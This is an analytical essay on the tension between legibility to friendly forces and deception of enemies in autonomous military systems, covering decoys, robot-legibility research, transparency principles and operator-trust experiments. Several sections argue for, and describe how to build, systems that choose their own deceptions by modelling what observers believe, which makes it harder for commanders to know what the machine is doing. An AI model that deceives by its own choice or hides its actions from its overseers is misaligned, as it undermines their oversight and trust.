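# Legibility and deception in autonomous military systems

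## Legibility, deception and the audiences of a military machine

Autonomous military systems are vehicles, aircraft, vessels and software that choose at least some of their own actions to pursue a goal that people have set. The armed forces that buy them want their own soldiers to be able to tell what a machine is doing and why, so that they can work beside it, correct it and take responsibility for its actions. They would also like the enemy to misjudge what it is doing and why. Roboticists study the first aim as legibility, and the second is a form of military deception. These aims conflict when friend and enemy can watch the same machine.

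### A decoy at the false breach point

Colonel Timothy Price spoke at the Association of the US Army's annual meeting in Washington on October 12, 2026, about getting through a defended obstacle such as a minefield. Price commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a brigade-sized American formation in Germany that fights mainly from Stryker armoured vehicles. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported the talk for the defence site The War Zone, and The Vanguard USA quotes from it at length.

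The Army calls such an operation a breach and divides it into five steps: suppress, obscure, secure, reduce, and assault. Units have traditionally used smoke to obscure. Price suggested that a unit could instead show the enemy signs of a breach in one place while it prepares the real one elsewhere. He would send an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying "some kind of decoy emitter", a transmitter that imitates a real unit's signals, to draw the enemy's attention and resources to the wrong place.

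As far as the public record shows, this is only a concept. *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) lists the use of ground vehicles among the skills the regiment now considers basic. But the regiment's early experiments with them focused on evacuating casualties and moving supplies, according to *2nd Cavalry Regiment Advances Army Transformation Through Innovation and Experimentation*, a military news release (DVIDS, March 2026). So the case illustrates a problem, but it is not evidence that the trick works. The trick also doesn't depend on much autonomy, because a soldier could drive the decoy by remote control.

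If the regiment tries it, with the false breach point in the north and the real one in the south, several audiences with different needs will form beliefs about the vehicle.

- **The commander** should believe the truth, and all of it: where the vehicle is, that its signals are false, whether the enemy has reacted, and whether anything has gone wrong.
- **Teammates nearby** can manage with less. They need to know which way the vehicle will go, that it is theirs, and that the headquarters they can suddenly hear on the radio does not exist.
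- **Allied units that nobody has told of the plan** are the awkward case. They should keep clear of the north and hold their fire, ideally without learning why. An allied company that takes the decoy for a real unit may move up to support a breach that will never come.
- **The enemy** should believe that a breach is coming in the north, early enough and for long enough to shift forces there.
- **Civilians** should believe that the vehicle is a military object and that the ground around it is dangerous, which is true, since a good decoy attracts fire.

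The third audience is a realistic one for this regiment. Nearly 1,000 personnel from the United States, Britain and partner nations took part in its spring exercise in Lithuania, according to DVIDS's *2d Cavalry Regiment Advances Counter-UAS Integration during Flytrap 5.0 in Lithuania*. One of the main training objectives was getting the systems of different allied formations to work together.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the path

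Legibility is the degree to which an observer can infer a system's goal from what it does. Predictability is the degree to which an observer who knows the goal can foresee what the system will do. The inferences run in opposite directions. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) expresses this as a pair of conditional probabilities. Write g for the goal and ξ for the motion. Legible motion makes P(g | ξ) high, the probability of the goal given the motion that the observer has seen. Predictable motion makes P(ξ | g) high, the probability of the motion given the goal. (How to turn these into scores that a planner can optimise is a matter for the section on planning.)

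The decoy vehicle's motion can be predictable without being legible, and the reverse. If a single road runs towards the obstacle and forks only at the end, north to the false breach point and south to the real one, a driver in a hurry will take it. The motion is then highly predictable to the commander, who knows that the vehicle is going north and can foresee nearly every metre of the trip. A soldier who doesn't know the destination can't infer it until the vehicle reaches the fork. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a laboratory version, in which a robot arm reaches for one of two adjacent objects. The straight path is efficient and predictable but ambiguous, while a path that curves away from the other object early takes more effort but reveals the target sooner.

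If the vehicle leaves the road at once and cuts north across the fields, its destination is legible, because anyone can see which end of the obstacle it is heading for. But its path is not predictable to the commander, who expected it to take the road and may wonder whether the steering has failed.

The vehicle's destination is the northern point, but its purpose is to make the enemy expect a breach there. An enemy officer who watches it cross the fields infers the destination correctly and the purpose wrongly. The decoy works only if its destination is easy to read. A machine is therefore legible only with respect to a particular goal and a particular observer. In *Explicability?*, a paper that sorts out the field's overlapping terms, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out that a plan can also be predictable to an observer who has the wrong goal in mind, because a machine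 can do what the observer expects while pursuing a different goal. The enemy officer could predict every turn the vehicle makes and still be wrong about its purpose.

What an observer infers also depends on what the observer thinks possible. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an office robot that can move down, left or right across a grid but never up. After a few steps it can no longer reach the mail, so a manager who thinks it fetches either mail or coffee can infer that it is going for the coffee. A manager who thinks it might also be emptying the bins, or might have broken down, cannot infer this from the same movements. The paper therefore gives the modelled observer an extra hypothesis, "I don't know how this machine works", under which any behaviour is about equally likely. With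 this hypothesis included, motion that counted as legible can become illegible, and also inexplicable, meaning that it fits nothing the observer expected.

An allied sentry who meets a driverless vehicle transmitting like a brigade headquarters is in the position of the second manager. The sentry probably won't guess that the vehicle is a decoy for a breach in the south, but will probably consider a malfunction or an enemy trick, and either explanation could get the vehicle shot at.

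Sreedharan and colleagues also remark in passing that someone who knows a robot's objectives and can anticipate its behaviour can plan around it "or even exploit it". They are writing about people who work with robots, but an enemy watches a robot in order to exploit it.

### Records, reasons and the public

Legibility and predictability concern people who watch the machine from outside. Other terms concern what people can learn about the process inside it, and writers on military AI often conflate these terms as "transparency".

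*Strict transparency* means that whoever runs a process makes information about it public, whether or not that information is useful. An army that announced that its vehicle steers by a neural network nobody can interpret would be strictly transparent on that point. *Traceability* is the ability to connect a system's outputs to the inputs that produced them. *Explainability* is traceability plus an account, in words a person can use, of why the input led to the output. *Full transparency* combines explainability with strict transparency, so people can explain the process and they publish what they know.

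When a decoy vehicle starts to transmit, the system is traceable if the log links the transmission to a sensor reading of an enemy drone overhead. The behaviour is explainable if an officer can add that the vehicle switched on because a decoy works only when someone detects its signal. The system would be fully transparent if the army published the log on its website, but this would expose the decoy and make it useless.

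Defence organisations have left strict transparency out of their AI principles because armed forces work with classified information and could not honour a general duty to publish. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's 2021 list includes "explainability and traceability". Neither list makes transparency a principle in its own right, although it is among the most common items in civilian codes of AI ethics. Traceability and explainability let an investigator find out who or what was responsible for a strike and help an operator anticipate the next output. They don't require publication, because the people who read the records can all hold clearances.

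Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, writes that armed forces tend to understand transparency narrowly, as "internal transparency", which covers what their own operators can know about a system. "External transparency", or openness towards others, is much less certain, and Marijan is unsure how far states will extend it even to allies. Besides ordinary secrecy, she identifies a security reason for limiting openness, which is that detailed knowledge of how a system works can help an attacker poison its data or interfere with its operation.

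Explainability can't replace legibility. A headquarters might be able to reconstruct a decoy's every action from the log by the following morning. That would help with accountability, but it would come too late for a sentry who had four seconds to decide whether to fire. A vehicle can also be legible without being explainable, if a neural network that nobody can explain drives it in a way that any bystander understands at a glance.

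### Hiding and misleading

Concealment keeps an observer from learning something true, while deception is meant to make the observer believe something false. Price's plan for the obscure step uses both. The emitter in the north deceives, while the regiment in the south conceals itself by controlling the heat from its vehicles and soldiers and using the radio with discipline. Each half depends on the other, since a fake breach will convince nobody if the real one shows up on a thermal camera. Russian forces appear to combine the two in a similar way. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy launchers in deliberately visible positions near operational equipment that is much better hidden.

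Planning researchers often use "deception" for both hiding the truth and showing something false. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older division between "hiding the true" and "showing the false" and treats them as alternative strategies for a robot with a hostile observer. Obfuscation, which in this literature means acting so that several goals remain possible in the observer's eyes, is a form of hiding because it leaves the observer unsure without creating a false belief. Provocation doesn't always involve deception either. In the suppress step, Price would fly cheap drones at the enemy so that the defenders switch on their radars and reveal the radars' positions, but the defenders may correctly identify what is flying at them.

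Concealment and deception should be kept distinct because they affect uninformed allies differently. Allies who know they lack information can wait or ask, but deception leaves them confident and wrong. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because Russian forces were known to be listening. Any friendly listener on that frequency who didn't know the call was fake would have heard the same false message from a real Ukrainian command post.

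Armies may not be able to rely on hiding, though. An article in Small Wars Journal argues for small-unit deception because so little now escapes notice. One drone that spots a fighting position, or one sensor that picks up a squad's radios, gives enemy commanders information they can act on directly. The article concludes, "When concealment fails, we must deceive." If that is right, friendly bystanders will encounter more false signals as well as fewer true ones.

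### Who chose the falsehood

A decoy can be a very simple machine. The Ukrainian company Clarum sells, or means to sell, an emitter called Mockingbird that records radio signals, stores them in a library and plays them back from a backpack, a fixed site or an uncrewed vehicle. TechRadar's *Mockingbird system uses fake RF emissions to bait enemy sensors* reports the company's claim that it can imitate radars, missile launchers and command posts, but notes that Clarum has published no independent measurements of how well it does so. When a device is used this way, a person decides what the enemy should wrongly believe, and the device follows a script to produce the signals. Price's vehicle, as he described it, works the same way, since the regiment picks the false breach point.

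A system chooses its own deceptions when nobody has specified the false belief in advance. A learning system given a goal such as "get the force across the obstacle with few losses" and trained against simulated defenders may come to feint north because feints won in practice. It can learn this by trial and error over millions of attempts, without modelling what the enemy believes. Other designs do model the observers. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents to act on what other players will come to believe. One of its tests is Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties in which a player must deceive opponents while coordinating with allies. The agents there need a separate estimate of each observer's perspective, because a single estimate for everyone would not let them treat allies and opponents differently. The decoy's task has the same structure, although results from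 a board game with a handful of players don't show how a system would perform on a battlefield.

Some cases fall between these. A vehicle might choose the recording from the library that best suits the drone overhead, while the regiment still decides that the enemy should expect a breach in the north. A workable test is who chose the false belief the enemy is meant to hold, not who chose the signal. The vehicle is still scripted by that test, though its timing may surprise people.

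The difference between a scripted decoy and a system that chooses its own deceptions matters most to the commander, who knows what is false in a script because the staff wrote it. When the system chooses, the commander has to find out which deceptions it is using, and may have to get that information from the system itself.

### When friend and enemy share a view

Legibility and deception conflict when a friend needs to believe some fact about the machine, the enemy must not believe it, and both have the same evidence about it. Two observers who see the same behaviour, start with the same ideas about what the machine might be doing, and reason in the same way will reach the same conclusion, so no way of steering the machine can inform one and deceive the other. In the scoring used by Yammanuru and colleagues, legibility and illegibility for the same view add up to 1, so any gain in one is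 an equal loss in the other. This follows from how they define the scores and is not a finding about robots, but it illustrates the conflict.

Both conditions are narrower than they look. Much of what friendly forces need to know is not secret. Engineers working beside the northern track want to be sure that the vehicle will not run them over, and the regiment would be pleased for the enemy to know the vehicle's route too. The problem arises only with facts such as "there will be no breach here", which an allied company needs to know before it commits its reserves and which the enemy must not learn.

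Friends and enemies also don't have to rely on the same evidence. A friend may stand where the enemy cannot see, have heard the plan at a briefing the night before, or receive an encrypted message. Such private channels make the conflict between legibility and deception mild, because the vehicle's visible behaviour can be aimed entirely at the enemy while friends learn the truth another way. An encrypted transmission still reveals that somebody is transmitting, which matters for the force hiding in the south but hardly at all for a vehicle whose job is to be heard.

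Legibility and deception conflict sharply when communications are lost and friendly forces must read the machine's intent from the same behaviour the enemy sees. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work on legible planning in which a robot's actions serve as an implicit message about its goal, which matters when robot and observer cannot communicate explicitly. Such a message is harmless in a factory, but at the obstacle the enemy receives it too.

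Losing the channel is a realistic possibility. Soldiers at the exercise in Lithuania practised under jamming, and Price's outline includes restraint on the radio in the same step as sending out the decoy. The ruse therefore limits friendly forces' means of learning that it is a ruse. A briefing beforehand partly makes up for this if the listeners have clearance and the vehicle keeps to the plan, but it does not help an allied company that nobody briefed.

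## The case for machines their human teammates can read

The conflict at the obstacle arises only if friendly forces need to understand the vehicle to do their jobs. The argument that they do has three premises.

1. People who work beside a machine must be able to anticipate what it will do, or they cannot work safely.
2. People who act on a machine's judgement must understand it well enough to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
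3. Commanders must be able to account for the force that a machine uses.

The conclusion is that designers should make a military machine transparent to its teammates, operators and commanders.

"Transparent" covers several properties here, and a designer could supply some without the others. To anticipate what a machine will do, teammates need it to be predictable, or legible if they don't know its goal. Relying on it seems to require explainability, and accounting for force requires at least traceability. The premises don't require an army to inform the enemy or the public. The argument also has a gap, because even if people must understand the machine, training might give them that understanding without any change to its design. The most interesting objection relies on this possibility.

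### What a teammate has to foresee

The US Army wants to run supply convoys with fewer drivers. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, cites a RAND estimate that a convoy of uncrewed trucks following a crewed lead truck would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. A soldier driving in such a convoy needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. If the soldier expects the truck ahead to stop and it swerves instead, they may collide. The brief describes an engineering approach in which designers would build systems from the start to answer "what if" questions in language the driver uses.

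In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that people need to be able to predict what a machine will do given a particular input, but don't need to know every move in advance. Operators can't list a drone's actions before it maps a network of tunnels, because it will meet things they didn't expect. Wood says the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. A team that knows the drone turns back when it loses its signal can plan around that, even if nobody knows where the signal will fail.

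With that reading the premise is hard to reject, but it doesn't yet require explanations. Anti-radiation missiles home on radar emissions, and ships' close-in guns pick out incoming threats mainly by speed and heading. Crews have used such weapons for decades, mostly without any AI in them. They need to know when the weapon works and when it doesn't, which training can teach them without making them engineers. (An enemy who learns the same rules can exploit them.)

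### What the Pentagon and NATO have promised

The US Department of Defense and NATO have both accepted a version of this conclusion. The traceability principle that the Department adopted in 2020 requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" behind its AI. It also requires methods, data sources and design documentation to be "transparent and auditable". Under NATO's 2021 principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review procedures and validation by NATO or its members. Both texts use "transparent" to mean open to inspection by the right people.

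The word "appropriate" is ambiguous in both. It could set a minimum level of understanding that every system has to reach, or it could allow an army to decide that for some systems the appropriate level is zero. The published principles give no threshold and are political commitments without legal force, so the officials who apply them largely decide what the word means.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, is more specific. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) quote its original requirements in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The interface between operator and weapon had to "be readily understandable to trained operators", "provide traceable feedback on system status" and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also barred a semi-autonomous weapon that lost communications from selecting and engaging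 targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen, which gives friendly troops something definite to expect under jamming.

The Department of Defense reissued the policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), that January. Wood cites it among the official documents that treat explainability as a relevant factor in developing and using such weapons. Commanders and operators still had to use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Breaking Defense quotes an official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive therefore does not ban weapons for being opaque, though they have to meet its requirements.

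The directive's status in late 2026 is less settled. On June 5 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending on July 24, when the legal site Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which calls for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some congressional Democrats fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input.

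Traceability is still in official use. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 directs software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. Its stated purposes include the "traceability of AI-driven components". Such a record would help an engineer find the source of a fault, but the instruction governs software development and does little to help a soldier standing next to the vehicle.

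### Experiments on when to follow a machine

Researchers can test the premise about reliance. They call it misuse when an operator follows a machine that is wrong, and disuse when an operator rejects one that is right. If understanding matters, operators who receive more information about a machine's reasoning should make both errors less often.

Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory built a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which describes three levels of information a software agent should show its operator. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and planning, level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts. The experiments that followed mostly varied how many of these levels appeared on screen.

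Barnes and colleagues summarise an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in 2016. Participants defended a simulated coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. In each of 24 scenarios, an agent offered two plans, A and B, and recommended A. Participants also received alerts about the situation, which supported A in 63 percent of scenarios and B in the rest. In eight scenarios they saw only the agent's plan, in eight they also saw its reasoning, and in eight they saw the plan, the reasoning and predicted outcomes.

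The arithmetic of such a task is simple. Let *a* be the share of the agent's recommendations that are right, *m* the rate of misuse (the share of wrong recommendations that the operator follows) and *d* the rate of disuse (the share of right ones that the operator rejects). With only two options, the share of correct decisions is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

An operator who accepts everything has *m* = 1 and *d* = 0, and so scores *a*, which was 63 percent here. Extra information improves decisions only if it lowers *m* or *d*.

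Misuse and disuse both fell with the two fuller displays, and participants reported more trust when they also saw predicted outcomes. Workload and response time did not get worse, although some earlier research had found that they did. This is useful for the military case because an explanation that slows an operator down can do more harm than good. It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because the laboratory's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size or the number of participants.

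The fullest display in that experiment also included information about uncertainty, so the results couldn't show whether the predictions or the uncertainty information had helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up. Participants made better decisions overall when the screen showed the agent's uncertainty, most clearly when they had to reject a bad recommendation. They did not report significantly more trust, but they relied on the agent more accurately, which is what the premise requires.

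Results from other tasks were more mixed. In two experiments with a simulated robot that accompanied an infantry squad, information about the robot's reasoning or predictions increased trust, but adding information about uncertainty had no further benefit. In a convoy simulation, an agent suggested route changes to participants who were supervising a drone, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a crewed one while watching for threats around their own vehicle. Short written reasons reduced misuse, but superfluous detail worsened performance. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where and in what format displaying uncertainty helps.

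Together, these experiments support the premise about reliance when people receive a modest amount of well-chosen information. They leave open two questions that matter at the obstacle. The first is whether the finding holds outside simulations, where all the experiments took place. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues were still calling for experiments under operational conditions. The second is whether it holds for a sentry who has only the vehicle's movements to go on, since the experiments informed people through a screen.

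*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines time pressure by treating the person and the machine as two decision cycles that run at different speeds, and identifying what can go wrong when one passes information to the other. Its example is an invented air traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, the system brings no benefit in that case. If this keeps happening, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) or start accepting them unread (misuse). The method is meant to find faults during design and is not an experiment, but it explains how a single defect could produce both errors that the Army measured.

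### Accounting for a strike

States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the law of armed conflict, commanders are also expected to show that their decisions to attack were reasonable. The commander of an autonomous weapon typically decides where to send it, for how long and against which kinds of target, and the weapon then selects targets within those limits. Test results and known limitations may be enough to justify the decision to send it.

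If an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong truck, investigators need to know whether its sensor misread the truck, an officer entered the wrong area, or the software failed. They can't find out without traceability, so the need for it follows fairly directly from the need for accountability. The case for explainability is weaker, though investigators will also want to know why the system acted as it did when they decide whether the same mistake could happen again.

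A change in US doctrine could make such records more important. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. A Pentagon official responded that commanders remain in charge of every decision and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If practice moves toward the doctrine, the person will contribute less to each action, and investigators will have to reconstruct more of it from the machine's records.

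### Accuracy, leaks and a good record

Some critics agree that explanations are desirable but do not think armies should require them. They argue first that opaque models can be more accurate. Deep neural networks often outperform systems that people can interpret, and in a weapon, lower accuracy can lead to a civilian's death or a lost battle. These critics think explanations mainly help people understand errors after they happen, which does not justify losing lives to a less accurate weapon.

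Researchers disagree about the size of the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Some researchers on explainable AI call it a myth. Critics agree that explainable models aren't always less accurate, but say that some are. That seems right, so an army would have to compare models task by task.

The comparison should also cover the operator and the model together. Suppose an opaque model is right 95 percent of the time, and its operator follows 90 percent of its wrong recommendations and rejects 2 percent of its right ones. By the formula above, the pair decides correctly 93.6 percent of the time. Suppose a more readable model is right 92 percent of the time, and its operator also rejects 2 percent of its right recommendations but follows only 40 percent of its wrong ones. This pair decides correctly about 95 percent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a less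 accurate model can lead to better decisions.

The accuracy objection is strong for decisions in which people have no useful part. The operator of the opaque model lowered its accuracy slightly, from 95 to 93.6 percent, and would have done better to leave it alone. If a ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile and nobody has time to intervene, only the model's accuracy matters, and on these figures the opaque model is more accurate. The objection is much weaker for decisions in which armies rely on a person to catch errors.

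Designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In the base-defence project, shared by three US armed services, the operator couldn't see how the agent computed its plans, but the screen compared them by fuel consumption, time to target and similar measures. That comparison may be what someone choosing between two plans needs, though it doesn't fully explain the model.

The worry about leaks is that explanatory material would help an enemy. Many defences that protect AI systems from manipulation work only while the attacker doesn't know about them. An enemy could learn what to disguise from an analysis of which features a targeting model depends on. Armies can classify the analysis, but spies steal secrets and rival engineers sometimes arrive at the same design independently, so on this argument the safest course is never to produce it.

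That course is also risky, because opaque models can be manipulated too, and an army that refuses to study its model's weaknesses may first learn of them when the enemy exploits them. A better answer is to restrict who sees which explanation. The driver of a following truck needs to know that the vehicle ahead will stop at an obstacle. The commander needs the vehicle's plan and the reasons for it. The engineers who maintain it need the detailed analysis, which can stay in a secure laboratory and off any vehicle that the enemy might capture. None of the three premises requires more than that. But the restriction creates a difficulty with uncleared allies, who may stand next to the machine without belonging to any of these groups.

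People can also trust a machine without an explanation. Radiologists rely on software they cannot interpret because it has been accurate before, and soldiers could do the same with a weapon that has a good record. A similar argument at the UN talks was that relying on an automated assessment in combat seems reasonable if false positives are very rare and the operational context corroborates the assessment.

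In stable conditions, a machine's record may justify trusting it. The record shows how often the machine has been right, which helps an operator estimate *a* in the formula, but it doesn't identify which recommendations to reject. It also comes from past conditions, which an enemy has good reason to change. Konaev and colleagues describe machine learning systems that perform well in testing and then fail in unfamiliar situations, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The argument from the UN talks allows for this by including corroboration, which requires a person who can compare the machine's assessment with other evidence, and an operator who sees some of the machine's reasoning has more to compare.

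### A handler instead of an explanation

Wood accepts the original argument's premise that people must be able to predict their machines and rely on them appropriately, but he doubts that explanations are the way to achieve this in combat. He thinks explanations mostly benefit the engineers who design a system and those who investigate when it misbehaves.

He starts with weapons that operate without human oversight. Nobody reads an explanation during such a mission, and an explanation written beforehand would have to cover every combination of angle, temperature and light the weapon might meet. The list would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out cases that matter. His argument seems correct, although it doesn't affect the value of records after the mission.

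Wood sees other dangers when a person does supervise the machine. An explanation can mislead. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier produced heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that it had used. The map supporting the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map supporting "flute". A soldier who had learned to treat such maps as justifications could confidently approve a mistake. Fuller explanations would take longer to read and might require a computer scientist to interpret them. An army might also conclude from the explanations that anyone can operate the system after general training, and so treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

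Wood instead proposes a relationship like the one between a combat dog and its handler. Nobody can extract the reasons for a dog's behaviour, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave, when it will misbehave and when it might do something unexpected. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but that a written description of them would be little use to a stranger who had never seen Buddy sniff normally. He thinks soldiers should get to know their machines in the same way, ideally by training with them, and that armies could then hold the handlers responsible for mistakes.

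Wood's strongest real case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. Wood attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between people and machines, and denies that opaque software caused it. But in the account he quotes, the causes were overconfidence in the system "coupled with a poor human–machine interface". The crew might have been less confident if a better display had shown them what information the system had and lacked. The case suggests that explainable algorithms are not enough and that operators also need interfaces they can understand under pressure, which Directive 3000.09 originally required.

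The Army's experiments support much of Wood's argument, since extra detail harmed performance in the convoy task. But short reasons and predictions reduced misuse among people who had not worked with the agent for long, which conflicts with his argument. Wood argues from analogy and examples, so the experiments, despite their limits, deserve more weight on this narrower point. Teams could also use both handlers and short explanations, and Wood allows that explanations might supplement good teamwork.

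Familiarity also has practical limits. Handlers get wounded or transferred, and what they know about their machines is hard to pass on, as the example of Buddy shows. A software update could change a vehicle's habits overnight, and nothing comparable happens to a dog. Wood suggests one handler for each system, or for a small group of linked systems, but armed forces often want autonomy so that one person can supervise many systems.

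The Army may not have time for long apprenticeships either. Guidance dated October 1, 2026 directs it to speed up the fielding of autonomous breaching systems and mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Few of the first soldiers to use those vehicles at an obstacle will know them as well as a handler knows a dog.

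## The case for machines that deceive the enemy

The predictable behavior that lets a handler anticipate a machine is just as useful to an enemy who has watched it for long enough. Sensors have made hiding so difficult that the enemy will often see the machine, and an enemy who can also predict it can avoid it, bait it or destroy it. False signals cost little to produce and make the enemy waste time and munitions. On this operational argument, autonomous systems should be able to deceive.

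Most of this is plausible, but the argument has two gaps. A machine can be unpredictable without giving false signals. The argument also leaves open how much of the deception a machine should work out for itself, because a vehicle that plays recordings chosen by a staff officer would meet its requirements as well as one that devises its own deceptions.

### Sensors and predictable machines

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, describes a battlefield where almost anyone can buy the means to see the enemy. Ukraine built several thousand drones in 2022 and could build around 2 million in 2025, and satellite companies sell images of most of the Earth's surface.

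War on the Rocks' *Military Deception*, an essay written for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, suggests that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. The hiding side has complete data about its own forces and can use it to produce convincing fakes, while the searcher has to work with data that is noisy, incomplete and possibly false. The essay also recalls an admiral's prediction that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone", which they still couldn't do two decades later.

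The case for deception survives even if the essay is right, because convincing fakes also make it easier to mislead.

An enemy can fool a predictable system, as happened in the Vietnam War. American aircraft dropped sensors along jungle trails, and computers directed bombers to whatever the sensors picked up. Vietnamese soldiers drew the bombers to places where there were no guerrillas by sending animals down the trails, leaving bags of urine beside the sensors meant to smell people, and playing tapes of engine noise next to the microphones.

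A force could avoid this trap without deception by making its systems respond less predictably. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017) explains that research on robot patrols commonly assumes a rational intruder who exploits whatever it knows about the defenders. A patrol that picks its route at random leaves such an intruder less to exploit without giving it false information.

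Deception adds some control over which mistake the enemy makes. Ryan and Singer distinguish between deception that leaves an opponent less certain and deception that makes the opponent more certain of the wrong thing. (The first kind overlaps with what planning researchers call obfuscation.) In a set of maxims drawn up in 1981, the CIA preferred the second kind where possible, and US joint doctrine says that a plan has to lead the enemy to a specific decision. Defenders who don't know where a breach will come may keep their reserves in the middle, but if they are sure it will come in the north, they may send the reserves there.

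### Decoys in Ukraine

In War on the Rocks, Maurin, who made the fake radio call at Pokrovsk, gives figures for the air war. Most of them are second-hand, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed foam or wooden drones into its attacks. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for the drone to pass as an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, and he puts their price below $10,000 each. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ryan and Singer describe dozens of decoys arriving almost nightly to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people who must identify the real threats.

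These prices favour the attacker only while defenders fire expensive missiles at decoys. Ukraine has since developed cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. If a decoy costs anything close to $10,000, a defender who destroys it with one Sting spends less than the attacker, but has one fewer interceptor for the armed drone behind the decoy.

Ground decoys are harder to justify on price. High-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces puts a mass-produced attack drone at $400, without its explosive or any special sensor, so the enemy could buy 25 drones for the price of the cheapest of these inflatables. Maurin would like to see radio emitters that cost a fraction of $400, but says no documentation shows anyone using them. An expensive decoy may still be worth buying if it saves a real tank or draws the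 enemy away from an attack, though that benefit is much harder to measure than the price of a missile.

Maurin's deception required little more than a radio call. His side didn't know who held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day, so he pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently their prisoner, coming out of a bunker and starting to check the trench. The Russians had overheard the call, and their reaction revealed that they held the position. But a person made the call and it deceived people, so the episode supports deception in general more than deception by machines.

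An attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 comes closer. According to Ryan and Singer, drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. Dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere, clearing mines and firing machine guns while small drones covered them from above. They took a section of trench without any soldier crossing the front line. It is hard to know how much the voices contributed, because the Russians had never faced this kind of attack.

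The same problem affects a September 2026 claim by the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, who called deception a key factor in an operation that recaptured the settlement of Nove. His corps also struck Russian electronic warfare systems and drone teams, and says it helped disrupt around 20,000 drones. The claim may also be biased, since it comes from the unit that won.

There is no public evidence of how decoys affect classifiers, the software that sorts sensor data into targets and everything else. Maurin thinks false signals could mislead this software or at least use up its capacity, but he says this effect is his own proposal and he has not observed it.

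These cases support using cheap false signals, including those sent by uncrewed machines. In all of them, as far as anyone has reported, people decided what false belief to give the enemy. Evidence about machines that make this decision themselves comes from laboratories.

### How a robot can decide to deceive

Wagner and Arkin describe their work in *Acting Deceptively* (2011) as arguably the first detailed study of robot deception. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded it. They borrow a broad definition of deception from biology: a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. The definition includes camouflage, which may do no more than hide the truth.

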